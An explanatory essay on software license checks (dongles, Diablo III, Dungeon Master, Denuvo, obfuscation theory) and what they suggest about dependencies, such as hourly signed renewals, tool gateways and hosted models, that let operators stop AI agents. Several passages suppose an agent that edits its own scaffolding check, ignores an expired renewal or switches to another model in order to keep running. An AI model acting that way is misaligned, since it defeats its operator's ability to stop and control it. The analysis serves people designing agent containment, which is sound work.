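# What the cracking of software license checks shows about dependencies built to contain AI agents

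## How license checks work and what it means to make an agent depend on its operator

A license check is code that tests whether a program may run and acts on the result. Software makers have used such checks for more than forty years, mainly to stop people from using copies they have not paid for. Outsiders have worked to get rid of the checks for nearly as long, usually by producing a crack, a changed copy of the program in which the check no longer has any effect.

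Security researchers now propose similar ties for AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model takes actions by itself, such as editing files or sending messages. These ties have a different purpose, which is to let the organisation running the agent, its operator, stop it. An engineered dependency is something the operator makes the agent need, such as a permission that expires, a cryptographic key, or a model on a server that the operator controls. When the operator stops supplying it, the agent should stop. People have decades of experience getting round license checks, and some of that experience carries over to agents that try to get round these dependencies, where nobody has such a long record to draw on.

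### The parts of a license check

Four things describe any license check: what it requests, what counts as proof, where the decision happens, and what follows from a refusal. Microsoft's office software is a convenient example because the company documents it in detail. Microsoft says that on activation the program sends the licensing service a token from the user's sign-in, an identifier that binds the installation to the device, the computer's name and hardware ID, and the customer organisation's identifier. In effect, the program requests confirmation that this person, on this machine, has a current subscription. A background process repeats the request daily, and the request must succeed at least once every 30 days.

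The proof here is a reply from Microsoft's servers. Other checks accept weaker proof. A product key, the string of letters and digits printed on old software boxes, only has to pass a mathematical test inside the program, so anyone who works out the test can produce more keys. A digital signature is strong proof because it is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

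The security of a license check depends on where the check runs as well as on how hard the license is to forge. A signature that nobody can forge does not protect the code that reads it. Microsoft keeps the subscription record on its own servers, but the code that turns features off runs on the customer's computer.

Software that fails a license check often restricts what the user can do rather than shutting down. Microsoft's office software goes read-only after more than 30 days offline and stays that way until it reconnects, according to George Mason University's *Do I need to be connected to the internet*. Microsoft also puts these products in a "reduced functionality mode" when an administrator removes a user's license. Software makers have a commercial reason to be lenient, since many of the people a harsher response would lock out are paying customers with a bad connection. An operator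 who wants an agent to stop at once doesn't have that reason, but an agent that shuts down whenever a check fails will also stop doing useful work whenever the network fails.

### Four historical kinds

A dongle is a small hardware device that must stay connected to the computer while the program runs. Collberg (2014), in *Software Protection*, a lecture course on cracking and its prevention, describes a program that periodically queries the dongle to check that it is present and genuine. His example dongle contains a little memory, a battery-backed clock, a unique identifier, a counter, a password, a random number generator and an encryption engine with a fixed key. In the simplest version, the program compares one returned value with the value it expects and exits if they differ. Thales' *License Dongles as Part of a Flexible Software Security Strategy*, a manufacturer's account, explains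 that the dongle's internal software can also control which features are available and how long the program runs. Thales concedes that the original design, in which the program only tested for the dongle's presence, is easy to break. Dongles cost money to ship, their batteries run down and customers lose them, which is why Collberg found them only on very expensive programs.

An activation server is a computer that a program contacts for permission. Some activations last forever and others need renewal. Large organisations that use Windows can run an activation server on their own network, and Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning* sets out the terms. The server activates desktop machines only after at least 25 computers have contacted it. Each activation is valid for 180 days, and by default the machine tries to renew every seven days. A machine can therefore stay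 activated for almost half a year without contact, and Microsoft then allows a further 30 days of grace before the machine enters "notification mode".

An expiry timer works without contacting anyone. The program holds a date, compares it with the current time and exits if the date has passed. Trial versions work this way. The weak point is the computer's clock, which the owner can set to any time. In Collberg's worked example, the program reads the time from the clock inside the dongle instead.

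Some license checks require the program to stay connected to a server for as long as it runs. *Diablo III* required this even of people playing alone. Customers disliked it because a fault in the maker's systems stopped a product they had bought from working. The term "always online" covers two different designs. In one, the server only confirms that the player has an account. In the other, it computes something the game cannot continue without.

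### A yes-or-no check and a withheld part

Someone who climbs over the turnstile at a public swimming pool can still swim, because the water is already there. But slipping into a music room without paying doesn't get anyone a piano lesson, since the room has a piano but no teacher.

Some license checks only give a yes-or-no answer that decides whether the program continues. If someone removes the check, the whole program still works. Other schemes withhold data, code or computation that the program needs, so removing the check is not enough to make it work. Most documented license checks are of the first kind, including the simple dongle test and the expiry timer.

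In *Virtual Leashing*, the computer scientists Dvir, Herlihy and Shavit wrote that cryptographic tests planted in a program can be removed with widely available tools. They proposed instead to withhold small but essential pieces of the program and run them on a server, which would provide the "missing functionality but never the missing code". They chose the code that releases memory. A running program constantly claims blocks of memory and gives them back when it no longer needs them. A leashed program lacks the instructions for giving memory back, so it reports to the server as it runs, and the server works out which blocks are free and sends back that information. If the connection is cut, the program soon runs out of memory. The researchers picked this task because it tolerates delay. A game can free memory a moment late, but it cannot pause for a distant server every time it draws a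 frame.

Withholding part of a program works only if the missing part is hard to reconstruct from the outside and stays missing. Dvir and colleagues' whole argument depends on the first condition. The second fails if the server sends the part even once, because the user's computer then has it. For example, many products ship in encrypted form and obtain a key after the license check succeeds. The computer has to decrypt the program before running it, and Dvir and colleagues noted that someone can capture the decrypted copy at that point.

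### Agents, tools and code

The US standards institute NIST defines an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The scaffolding is an ordinary program that passes text to the model, carries out what the model requests and feeds the results back.

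An agent carries out tasks by using tools. The model receives a description of the available tools and produces a structured request, the scaffolding or another host program executes it, and the model uses the result in its next round of reasoning. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) deliberately defines a tool invocation broadly, as any request from a model that causes a system outside it to read, write, compute, send or otherwise act. The paper cites a count of 177,436 tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to find and call tools. Permission usually takes the form of a token, a piece of data that a service accepts as evidence of what the bearer may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*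 (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth, a long-established standard for such tokens, as the Model Context Protocol's main method of authorizing agents.

Code access means that the agent can read and change program files and run the result. Coding agents need it to do their job. The files they can reach may include their own scaffolding, which would give them roughly the same access to the checks on them as a customer has to a program on a home computer.

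### An agent that needs a renewal every hour

Suppose an agent must get a signed renewal from its operator every hour. The renewal is a short message with the agent's identity and the time, and the operator's signature makes it impractical to forge. If the operator stops issuing renewals, the last one expires within the hour.

Published designs come close to this. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, starts from agents that dispatch sub-agents, each with an access token valid for an hour. An operator who shuts down the parent may find the sub-agents still at work until their tokens expire. In Deochake's design the parent sends out a signed "heartbeat" at short intervals, and the services that the sub-agents contact reject any request without a recent one. The longest time a sub-agent can keep going after the parent stops is

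W ≤ W_max + Δ + ε

where W_max is the age at which a heartbeat becomes stale, Δ is the interval between heartbeats and ε allows for clocks that disagree. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, Deochake puts the worst case at 40 seconds, against 3,600 for the hour-long token. The running example sits at the slow end of that range, which makes no difference to the question of whether the agent can get past the check.

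The timing of the check matters. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns that when a system checks permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker can later exploit the outdated permission. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) states the remedy as a formal rule. Every protected action needs a lease (a time-limited permission) that is valid at the moment of the action. A single lease must cover the whole action, because two narrow leases together might permit something that neither should.

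None of this settles who reads the renewal. There are three versions of the example, and they differ only in that.

In the first version, the agent's own scaffolding code checks for a fresh renewal and exits if there is none. This is a yes-or-no check, and an agent with code access may be able to edit the file that contains it. Deochake similarly argues that a compromised agent can bypass guardrails, the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, because they run inside its own execution context. The most similar license check is an activation server with renewal, with an expiry timer running between contacts.

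In the second version, the check is done by a tool gateway, a service run by someone else that stands between the agent and its tools. The gateway holds the passwords for the database and the mail system, and it forwards a request only while the renewal is current. The agent can't change the gateway by rewriting its own files. Surapani and colleagues compare six places where such a check can go and find that a check close to the resource has more power to enforce a decision than one close to the model, but less information about the task. A gateway also governs only what passes through it, so it doesn't cover other routes to the same database or tools on the agent's own machine. The nearest historical match is a dongle with a key inside. This is the loosest of the three matches, because the dongle sat on the customer's desk, while the gateway is outside the agent's control.

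In the third version, the model runs on someone else's server, and the agent's machine holds only the scaffolding. Every step of reasoning requires a call to that server. When the renewal lapses, the server stops responding, and the scaffolding has no model to choose its next action. This corresponds to the more demanding kind of permanent connection, in which the server does part of the program's work. How well this contains the agent depends on how hard the model is to replace, since scaffolding that can call one model can often call another.

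| Where the check sits | Who controls that place | Closest license check | What still works without a renewal if the agent gets round the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own code | Possibly the agent, if it has code access | Activation server with renewal, plus expiry timer | Everything |
| In a tool gateway | Whoever runs the gateway | Dongle that holds a key | The model, local tools and any tool with another route |
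| At the server that hosts the model | Whoever hosts the model | Permanent connection in which the server does part of the work | The scaffolding, until it finds another model |

### What people conclude from the record

There are four competing views of what the history of license checks means for a design like this. The first is that a check on a machine the attacker controls will always be broken. The second is that a check is worth having for the delay, even if it is eventually broken. Rabin and Shasha (2005) took this position in *Preventing Piracy While Preserving Privacy*, where they called their own scheme a "software speed bump". The third, which underlies virtual leashing, is that a dependency holds when a part the program needs is kept off the attacker's machine. The fourth is that the check itself adds risk, because it is one more component that can fail or be attacked. The Australian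 Signals Directorate and its partners make the general point that every component of an agentic system widens the attack surface, the set of places an attacker can reach and misuse.

A person can hold several of these views at once. Someone who expects every local check to be cracked may still pay for a month's delay, and someone who trusts a hosted model may still worry about what happens when the host goes down. The disagreements matter in practice when an operator has to choose among the three versions, or decide whether to put a check in the agent's own code at all.

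A cracked license check shows that someone with certain skills, tools and time could defeat a check with that design and its decision in that place, but not whether an agent would try, whether it would have the skill, or whether anyone would notice before it succeeded. A person who cracks a game works in private on his own machine and loses little if he fails a hundred times, while an agent may have to make its attempts on a computer that its operator is watching.

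## The view that a check on the attacker's own machine always falls

This view rests on the customer's control of the computer. A license check on a customer's machine is part of a file that the customer can open, read, change and rerun as often as they like. *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000), makes the argument with two imaginary customers. Joe User wants a free copy of a program but has no special skill, so almost any protection stops him. Jane Hacker knows how to take programs apart. "The problem is that Jane controls her computer," Schneier wrote. If she is skilled enough, she can disable the security code. The manufacturer can only make this harder, and the difficulty is part of what attracts someone like Jane.

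Schneier's best example comes from online games. Players of *Quake* wrote bots, helper programs that reacted faster than any human. The game's designers could not reliably shut them out because the software meant to enforce fair play ran on the players' own computers. Some companies solved the problem for tournaments by holding the final rounds at trade shows, on computers the companies controlled.

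Schneier (2001) argued in *The Futility of Digital Copy Prevention* that digital files cannot be made uncopyable, even if there are few Janes. A safe that keeps out 99.9% of burglars is a good safe, because the one in a thousand who could open it will probably never come across it. Copy protection with the same success rate fails, because that one person can put the break into a program and give it to everybody else.

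Others reached the same conclusion by different arguments. Technology Liberation Front's *Why DRM Doesn't Work* (2007) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who pointed out that encryption normally protects a sender and a receiver against outsiders, but in copy protection the receiver is also the person the system must guard against. In *Copy protection technology is doomed* (2001), the computer scientist Dan Wallach predicted that determined people would keep finding ways around copy protection, as they always had.

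Much of this argument concerned music and films, where it is strongest. A DVD player has to decrypt a film to show it, and according to Schneier, the people who defeated the DVD industry's encryption took the film after the player had decrypted it. Nobody can rebuild a spreadsheet program by recording what appears on the screen, so for programs the argument depends on Jane's ability to edit the code. It also depends on skilled pirates wanting to try and then sharing what they make, neither of which follows from who controls the machine.

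### Protected floppy disks

Games sold on floppy disks provide the best early record of purely local checks. In *A Pirate's Life for Me, Part 3* (2016), the games historian Jimmy Maher concludes that crackers eventually beat every scheme, and that few lasted "much more than a day or two". He doesn't give a count, and the famous games he writes about drew the keenest crackers, so his estimate probably describes popular games better than software in general.

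A pirate could either copy the disk exactly, protection included, or crack the game so that it ran from an ordinary disk. *Microsoft Adventure*, released in late 1979, was one of the first games with protection against copying. A floppy disk stores its data in concentric rings called tracks, which the computer finds by number. Microsoft gave the tracks unusual numbers and added a short piece of code that let the computer follow them, so ordinary copying programs failed. *Byte* magazine called the game "a nightmare for the software pirate". An Australian teenager named Nick Andrew had a working duplicate after about two days. He then realised that he could write the game to a normal disk, which anyone could copy.

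Four years later, the young company Origin Systems put much more effort into protecting *Ultima III*, because its future depended on the game's sales. Its programmers used less than half of the disk, moved the directory to an unexpected place, and changed the markers around each block of data according to a table that only the game contained. But the game still had to read its own disk, so the disk also held a routine that could read this format. Crackers used that routine to read the data and an ordinary program to copy it. Any program that works for a paying customer has to contain, or be able to get, whatever it needs to get past its own protection.

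By the middle of the decade, publishers could buy ready-made protection, typically from firms of one to three young men. Several publishers used one such product, RapidLok, on the Commodore 64 from early 1986. It stored part of each disk in its own format, left the rest in the standard format so that the computer could start the game, and kept an encrypted set of checksums, which are numbers computed from the data that reveal any change to it. A cracker known as Mitch became the specialist in removing RapidLok. His versions worked, but they loaded far more slowly because they could not use RapidLok's format, which was five or six times faster to read than the standard one. This is a rare early case of a crack that made a game worse for its users, and the slowdown seems to have been a side effect of a format designed for speed as well as protection. Paying customers whose disk drives were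 slightly out of adjustment sometimes could not load RapidLok games at all.

The pattern continued after the floppy disk era. Schneier noted that unprotected copies of Stephen King's *Riding the Bullet* turned up two days after the supposedly secure e-book went on sale in 2000.

### Dungeon Master

The main exception is *Dungeon Master*, a role-playing game that FTL released for the Atari ST computer on 15 December 1987. Maher reports that crackers needed more than a year to defeat its copy protection. Hackaday's *Copy Protection In The 80s, Showcased By Classic Game Dungeon Master* gives the time as about a year, when other games were cracked within days or hours.

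FTL began by making exact copies impossible. It duplicated its own disks on a modified machine that could write patterns a customer's drive could read but not write. One was a "fuzzy" spot that a drive read sometimes as 1 and sometimes as 0. A copied disk had a fixed 1 or 0 there. The game read the spot repeatedly, and if the result never changed, it treated the disk as a copy. FTL patented the idea.

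The remaining option was cracking, which the game resisted in an unusual way. It tested the disk from about half a dozen places in its code, including one inside a file that appeared to hold only pictures. When a test failed, the game kept running and became unstable some minutes later. Pirate bulletin boards filled up with cracked versions that seemed fine until someone had played them for a while.

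The delayed failure probably protected the game as much as the fuzzy spot did. A cracker normally makes a change, starts the program and knows within seconds whether the change worked. With *Dungeon Master*, each attempt took many minutes of play, and a game that was still running might just not have reached the next check. The checks were all yes-or-no, and FTL had not withheld anything the game needed, so the whole game worked once crackers had found every check.

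Doug Bell, who wrote both the game and the software part of its protection, later argued that it proved secure anti-piracy schemes are viable. By his figures, FTL sold more than one copy for every two Atari STs, a rate he reckoned was at least ten times that of any other game on any machine. Bell has a stake in that reading. *Dungeon Master* was also an extraordinary game, and nobody can say how many copies it would have sold with weaker protection. Maher calls it "something of an historical aberration", though he agrees that the delay lasted through the period in which a game makes its money.

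### Dongles

A dongle moves the hard-to-copy object from the disk to a separate device. How much this helps depends on what the program gets back from the device. Information theory has a simple measure for this. An answer that had a probability *p* of coming up carries

log₂(1/*p*) bits

of information. If the answer is always the same, *p* is 1 and the answer carries nothing.

*Defeating a 40-year-old copy protection dongle* (Brant, 2026) describes a device of this kind. Dmitry Brant, a programmer, was helping a friend's accounting firm move away from software it had used for four decades. The dongle guarded a compiler, a tool that turns source code into a program the computer can run. The compiler's check exchanged signals with the dongle for a few seconds and arrived at a number. Brant saw that the exchange had no inputs that could change between runs, so the number had to be the same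 every time. He changed the check to produce that number without the dongle. He didn't know the number at first, but there were few enough candidates for a script to try them all.

The compiler also copied its own check into every program it built. Once Brant altered the compiler, the programs it produced no longer needed the dongle either. This was the opposite of FTL's approach, because a single discovery defeated every copy of the check. Brant acknowledges that the compiler's makers may have made poor use of a better device.

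The example dongle in Collberg's lectures also gives a fixed reply when the program tests whether it is present. Collberg advises disguising the calls to the dongle and mixing in meaningless ones, so that a cracker cannot strip them out automatically. Disguise makes a call harder to find, but a cracker who finds it can remove it as easily as before.

If a dongle's answers are predictable, an attacker can also emulate it, imitating its answers so that the program runs without changes. Collberg shows an advertisement from a company that offered emulators for "any protection" and priced them by the type of dongle, regardless of the program's price. The claim to cover any protection is sales talk, but the pricing suggests that the work was in understanding a type of dongle, and that the company could then reuse that work for other programs.

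A dongle with a secret key inside can be much harder to emulate. The program sends a new random number each time, and the dongle returns a result that only the key could have produced. Recorded answers are then useless, and a guess at a 128-bit answer has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. But if the program only compares the result with what it expects and then carries on or exits, a cracker can change what happens after the comparison without attacking the dongle, and stronger cryptography does not make that any harder.

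Deleting the test for a dongle is not enough to crack a program that needs the dongle's output. Collberg's example dongle can encrypt and decrypt data, and dongles now commonly have their own processors, so a software maker can have the device decrypt something the program needs or carry out some of its calculations. Without the dongle, the program lacks that data or those results. How hard they are to replace depends on the design. If the dongle decrypts the same file at every start, one paying customer can capture the result and share it. If it computes a new answer from new data each time, the cracker has to work out what happens inside the device or physically open it. Schneier thought that people with enough motivation would break hardware schemes too. That may be right, but it depends on how hard it is to attack chips in a laboratory, and the ease of editing a file on one's own disk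 doesn't support it.

### Expiry timers

An expiry timer usually relies on the computer's clock, which the customer can set. The customer also controls the stored date and the code that compares the two. A program can record the latest time it has read from the clock and refuse to run if the clock later shows an earlier time, but that record is also on the customer's disk, and the customer can replace it with an older one by restoring an older copy of the disk.

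In Collberg's example, a battery-powered clock in a dongle gives the program a better source of time. But the cut-off date is still a number in the program's code, and the program still compares the time with that date and exits if the date has passed. Fetching the time from a server over a secure connection has the same limitation, because the check stays in the program's code.

Schneier looked at a commercial version of this idea, e-mail that was supposed to become unreadable after a certain date. He thought it hopeless against a recipient who wanted to keep the message. But he noticed that the more sensible companies were selling it to customers who worried about honest employees forgetting to delete old mail, and about lawyers who might demand that mail years later. An expiry date deals with those worries quite well, because nobody at the recipient's end is trying to defeat it.

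The same distinction applies to an agent that needs an hourly renewal and checks for it in its own code. The check would stop an agent that somebody had started and forgotten about, or one whose operator had gone offline. An agent that was trying to continue and could edit that code would be in the position of the recipient who wants to keep the message.

### Whether a program can hide its own check

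A software maker who accepts that customers can read the code might obfuscate it, which means rewriting the program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Game makers do this to keep players from modifying their products. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes that people regularly break this ordinary kind of obfuscation, and he compares it to the Caesar cipher, the ancient code that shifts each letter along the alphabet.

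The computer scientist Boaz Barak blames this on what he calls fuzzy security. An inventor builds an obfuscator without defining exactly what it should hide, an industry adopts it, an attacker breaks it, and the inventor adjusts it and tries again. Testing does not help much. Barak imagines a function that "usually returns the sum of its two inputs". Hours of testing with normal inputs can give a programmer some confidence in that function, because normal users will supply similar inputs, but an attacker looks for the inputs that nobody tested.

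Cryptographers wanted a definition of obfuscation that they could prove something about. The most ambitious one, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that having the obfuscated code teach users nothing more than they could learn by sending the program inputs and receiving its outputs. This would have been enough to make a local license check hold. Suppose the program returns a useful result only when the user supplies a valid license. Someone without a license who could only send inputs would receive nothing except refusals. Since the obfuscated code would reveal nothing more, they couldn't extract a working program from it, even with complete control of the computer.

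In 2001, Barak and his co-authors proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. The idea of the proof is a pair of functions that betray each other. Choose two long random strings, α and β, and keep them secret. The first function returns β if it receives α, and otherwise returns zero:

C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise.

The second function takes a program P as its input, runs it on α for a limited number of steps, and gives up both secrets if the result is β:

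D(P) = (α, β) if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can run these functions but not read their code will almost certainly see only zeros. If α is 128 bits long, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A person who had tried a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered roughly a trillionth. Getting anything else out of D is no easier, because D returns zero unless the person supplies a program that produces β from α, and writing such a program means guessing β.

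Someone who has the code of both functions can extract both secrets in one step by giving the code of C to D, which runs it on α, gets β, and returns both. Obfuscation cannot prevent this, because an obfuscated version of C is useless unless it behaves as C does. Knowing α and β, the person can then rewrite both functions in plain form. The full proof combines the two functions into a single program. Buterin's summary is that a user who has a program's code can apply the program to that code, which someone without the code cannot do.

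### What the theorem leaves open

This result shows that some programs are impossible to obfuscate to the locked-room standard. It does not prove that every license check will fall, though people sometimes read it that way. The proof uses programs that nobody would write for any other reason, and a particular spreadsheet or game might still be possible to protect. The theorem also does not show how much effort it would take to break an obfuscated program of some other kind.

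Later work has narrowed this possibility without ruling it out. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, Goldwasser and Kalai start from a result by Canetti and Wee, who showed how to obfuscate point functions under certain assumptions. A point function gives one answer for a single secret input and another for everything else. Goldwasser and Kalai argue that obfuscation is unlikely to protect most useful programs and fail only for contrived ones once the attacker may have some extra information along with the obfuscated program. A cracker usually does have some, such as an earlier version of the product or a manual.

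Researchers also tried a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them was obfuscated. This does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. But *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a result by Goldwasser and Rothblum that, for efficient obfuscators, meeting this goal is equivalent to hiding as much as any obfuscator could. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) showed how to build such an obfuscator from four assumptions that cryptographers already had good reasons to believe.

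The difficulty now is program size and running time. In one early line of constructions, a program of size *s* grew to on the order of *s*^10.92, which researchers then reduced to *s*^5. Even at *s*^5, ignoring constant factors, a program of a thousand units would grow to 10¹⁵. Buterin calls the running time of the best-founded current schemes "literally galactic". He puts it at more than λ¹⁰, where λ is a measure of security that people usually set to 100 or 120, which comes to at least 10²⁰.

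Two other approaches give up some certainty for speed. Diamond iO, the subject of Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), relies on less tested assumptions and brings the running time down to what he calls merely "planetary", which is still too slow to use. Local mixing drops the usual mathematical foundations. It adds junk to a program's circuit, shuffles the circuit and repeatedly replaces small pieces with different ones that do the same job. Buterin calls this "a wild and risky bet" that follows many failed attempts in *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026). Hash functions, the scrambling functions that much of computer security relies on, went through three decades of attack and repair. Local mixing's inventors hope that AI can help them get through a similar process in a few years.

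In principle, a program could one day carry a check that its owner cannot remove, and the 2001 theorem does not rule that out. But as Buterin points out, an obfuscated program cannot prevent people from copying it, so it cannot reliably keep track of anything that changes. This matters for renewals because the owner could save a copy while the license was valid and go back to it later. The old copy would accept an old renewal and an old clock reading just as it did the first time. To verify that a renewal is recent, the program needs evidence from a source its owner doesn't control.

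### A hidden password and an exposed branch

A password test is a point function, because it gives one answer for the right password and another for everything else. Programs have long been able to perform this test without containing the password. They store a value computed from the password that is easy to check and impractical to reverse, so someone can read all of the code and still not know the password.

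That protects the password, but the program still has to act on whether the password is correct. It does so at a branch, a point in the code where it continues one way if the password is correct and another way if it isn't. A cracker who changes the branch so that both outcomes lead the same way can type anything and doesn't need the real password. An agent's signed renewal has the same weakness if the agent's own code verifies it.

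A password can protect a program if the program depends on it for more than a yes-or-no check, for example as the key that decrypts most of the code. An attacker who changed the branch that checks the password would then reach only unreadable data. However, a single customer with a valid password could still share the password or the decrypted program.

### How long a local check lasts

Someone who accepts nearly all of this could still want a check in local code, because a check that always falls may take a long time to do so. Nick Andrew needed about two days to duplicate *Microsoft Adventure*, while the protection on *Dungeon Master* lasted more than a year, although both ran entirely on the customer's computer. The accounting firm's dongle was far weaker than the protection on *Dungeon Master*, yet the firm was still keeping an old computer running for it in 2026, presumably because nobody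 with Brant's skills had had a reason to look at it before. How long a check lasts therefore depends on how many capable people want to remove it and how quickly they can tell whether an attempt has worked, as well as on the quality of the check.

Bell wrote that he knew crackers would eventually break the protection, and that the longer it held out, the less damage FTL would suffer when they did. The makers of Denuvo, a protection system for current games, sell it on much the same reasoning. An agent's operator might need far less time than a games company does. If its staff notice within a day that an agent is running without a valid renewal, a check that would take the agent two days to get past lasts long enough.

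## The view that delay is worth having

Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto, has made a business of Doug Bell's reasoning about *Dungeon Master*. It sells publishers a protection system of the same name for PC games. A big game earns most of its money in the weeks after release. If the protection lasts that long, the publisher has got what it paid for, and a crack a year later does little harm. According to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026), game companies were pleased to pay for the delay, even though many legitimate customers found the system a nuisance.

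The argument is over when a local check falls and what the time before that is worth, and Denuvo has left evidence on both.

### How Denuvo works

Denuvo begins with an activation server. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* explains that the system takes a fingerprint of the player's hardware, limits the number of activations and has to contact Denuvo's servers again from time to time. The fingerprint ties the activation to one machine, so a game copied onto a friend's computer won't run.

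Up to this point, Microsoft's office software works in much the same way. Publishers pay Denuvo for the effort it puts into guarding the code that acts on the server's answer. A game with Denuvo keeps verifying the machine after start-up, from many places in the code, much as *Dungeon Master* tested its disk from half a dozen.

Denuvo also obfuscates the code around those checks with a virtual machine. It translates parts of the game into instructions for a processor that doesn't exist, and the game includes a small program that imitates this processor. A cracker's usual tools read instructions for real processors, so the cracker first has to work out how the invented one behaves. Imitating a processor is slower than using a real one. Players have complained about stuttering for years, but Denuvo denies that its system affects performance.

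All of this happens on the player's computer, which must hold everything the game needs between contacts with the server. Denuvo also runs with the privileges of an ordinary application. It installs no drivers, the programs that work closely with Windows, and it relies on Windows for information about the hardware. Some older protections intruded much further into customers' systems, and Denuvo's more limited access became a weakness in 2026.

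### Holding times from 2014 to 2025

Crackers took about a month to beat the first version of Denuvo in 2014, a delay that Tom's Hardware calls almost unheard of at the time. An upgraded version held for about a year and a half, and the leading crackers nearly gave up. But during 2017 cracks on the day of release became normal again, and Schneier (2017) noted one such case in his blog post *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*. A reader replied that a single day made the protection "commercially useless", because copy protection makes the publisher a monopolist while a game is new, and one day of monopoly could hardly make up for the license fee, the support costs and the anger of customers whose games malfunctioned. By this strict version of the delay view, Denuvo was failing in 2017.

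Denuvo recovered by issuing new versions. Around the beginning of 2018, the Italian group CPY cracked version 4.8. TechPowerUp reported that Denuvo had expected this and had quietly prepared a successor. The publisher of *Marvel vs. Capcom: Infinite* had already moved that game to the new version in an update. Such an update can't recall cracked copies people are already sharing, so it mainly helps games that nobody has cracked yet.

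In July 2018 a 21-year-old cracker known as Voksi beat the newest version of Denuvo by himself and promised to continue until no game used it. Through this period crackers were again spending weeks or months on a single title, and that delay was roughly what publishers were paying for. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018) did not account for this delay when it concluded that a product one motivated young man could defeat repeatedly was a poor thing to build a business on. Crackers achieved a full crack in 2019, and further updates from Denuvo then slowed them down again.

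Denuvo's best years were 2020 to 2025. Apparently only two people were cracking its current versions, first Empress and later voices38. Most games that used it stayed uncracked, and the rest were usually cracked long after release.

It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the protection and how much to the shortage of people attacking it. Sanna, Verstraete and colleagues (2026) note that the evidence on this type of software protection has come mainly from limited empirical research. They build statistical models of the effort an attack requires, using the example of a player trying to find a resource inside a running game. Nobody has published such a model for Denuvo. Its record consists of the dates on which games were cracked, and a crack six months after release may have taken six months of hard work or one week of work by someone who was busy until then.

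### What a crack costs a publisher

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated the value of the delay in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in *Entertainment Computing*. He studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, a large online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

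Volckmann compared Denuvo games with one another, because publishers are more likely to buy protection for games they expect to sell well, which would have made a comparison with unprotected games misleading. He used the timing of the cracks. If that timing is close to random, games cracked early and games cracked late should otherwise have sold alike, and a sales gap that opens after a crack shows the crack's effect. He looked for traits that might predict a quick crack and found none. TechSpot reported that popularity, price, genre and game mechanics all seemed to make no difference to how quickly a game was cracked.

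The estimate depends on this assumption. The assumption is plausible for a period in which a few crackers chose their targets by taste and convenience, but it would fail if their choices also depended on something Volckmann could not measure. For example, if they first cracked games that players were talking about with unusual excitement, those games would have sold better than the others without a crack, and the comparison would understate the damage.

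Volckmann did not have sales figures either, so he used the number of new reviews on Steam and the average number of people playing as stand-ins. If a constant share of buyers write reviews, a fall of a fifth in new reviews means a fall of a fifth in sales, whether that share is one in fifty or one in a hundred. The share can even change from week to week, as long as it changes in the same way for cracked and uncracked games. Reviews become a poor measure of sales only if the crack itself changes how likely buyers are to write one. For example, paying customers might react to news of a crack by posting complaints that pirates now have the better version, which would keep review numbers up while sales fell. Player counts respond slowly when sales drop because they include people who bought the game weeks before.

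In *PC-Spiele werden wegen Denuvo-Einsatz abgewertet*, the Rotterdam School of Management describes its research, which suggests that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it. This hardly weakens Volckmann's comparison, because he counted reviews instead of averaging their scores and because all 86 games had Denuvo. But it points to a cost that his figures omit, the sales lost to people who refuse to buy games with Denuvo. His figures show how much revenue a crack destroys in a protected game, and a publisher has to subtract those lost sales and Denuvo's fee from that amount to find what the protection is worth.

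The later a game is cracked, the less revenue its publisher loses. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its release week earns about 20% less than it would have with the protection intact. The loss falls to about 5% if the crack comes after six weeks, and to nearly zero after twelve. For a game that would have earned $50 million, a crack in the first week costs about $10 million, and a crack after six weeks costs about $2.5 million. The first six weeks of delay are therefore worth about $7.5 million to the publisher, and the next six at most $2.5 million.

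A simple model explains most of this. If a crack takes away a fixed share *d* of all later sales, the total loss from a crack in week *w* is

L(*w*) = *d* × (share of revenue still to come after week *w*).

At release all the revenue is still to come, so *d* is about 20%. A 5% loss at six weeks then means about a quarter of the revenue was still to come. If late buyers are less tempted by piracy than early ones, *d* shrinks as the weeks pass, and more than a quarter may have been still to come.

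News reports of the study give different averages, mainly because the abstract, which TweakTown quotes, contains two easily confused quantities. One is the average loss when a game is cracked very early, which is 20%. The other is the share of revenue that Denuvo actually protected across the games, which depends on how long the protection lasted and has a mean of 15% and a median of 20%. For example, if Denuvo had saved 20% for three games out of four and nothing for the fourth, the median would be 20% and the mean 15%. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* presents the 15% and the 20% as the revenue that cracked games lost. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives an average loss of 19% for cracked games, which is comparable to the 20% for an early crack, not to the 15%.

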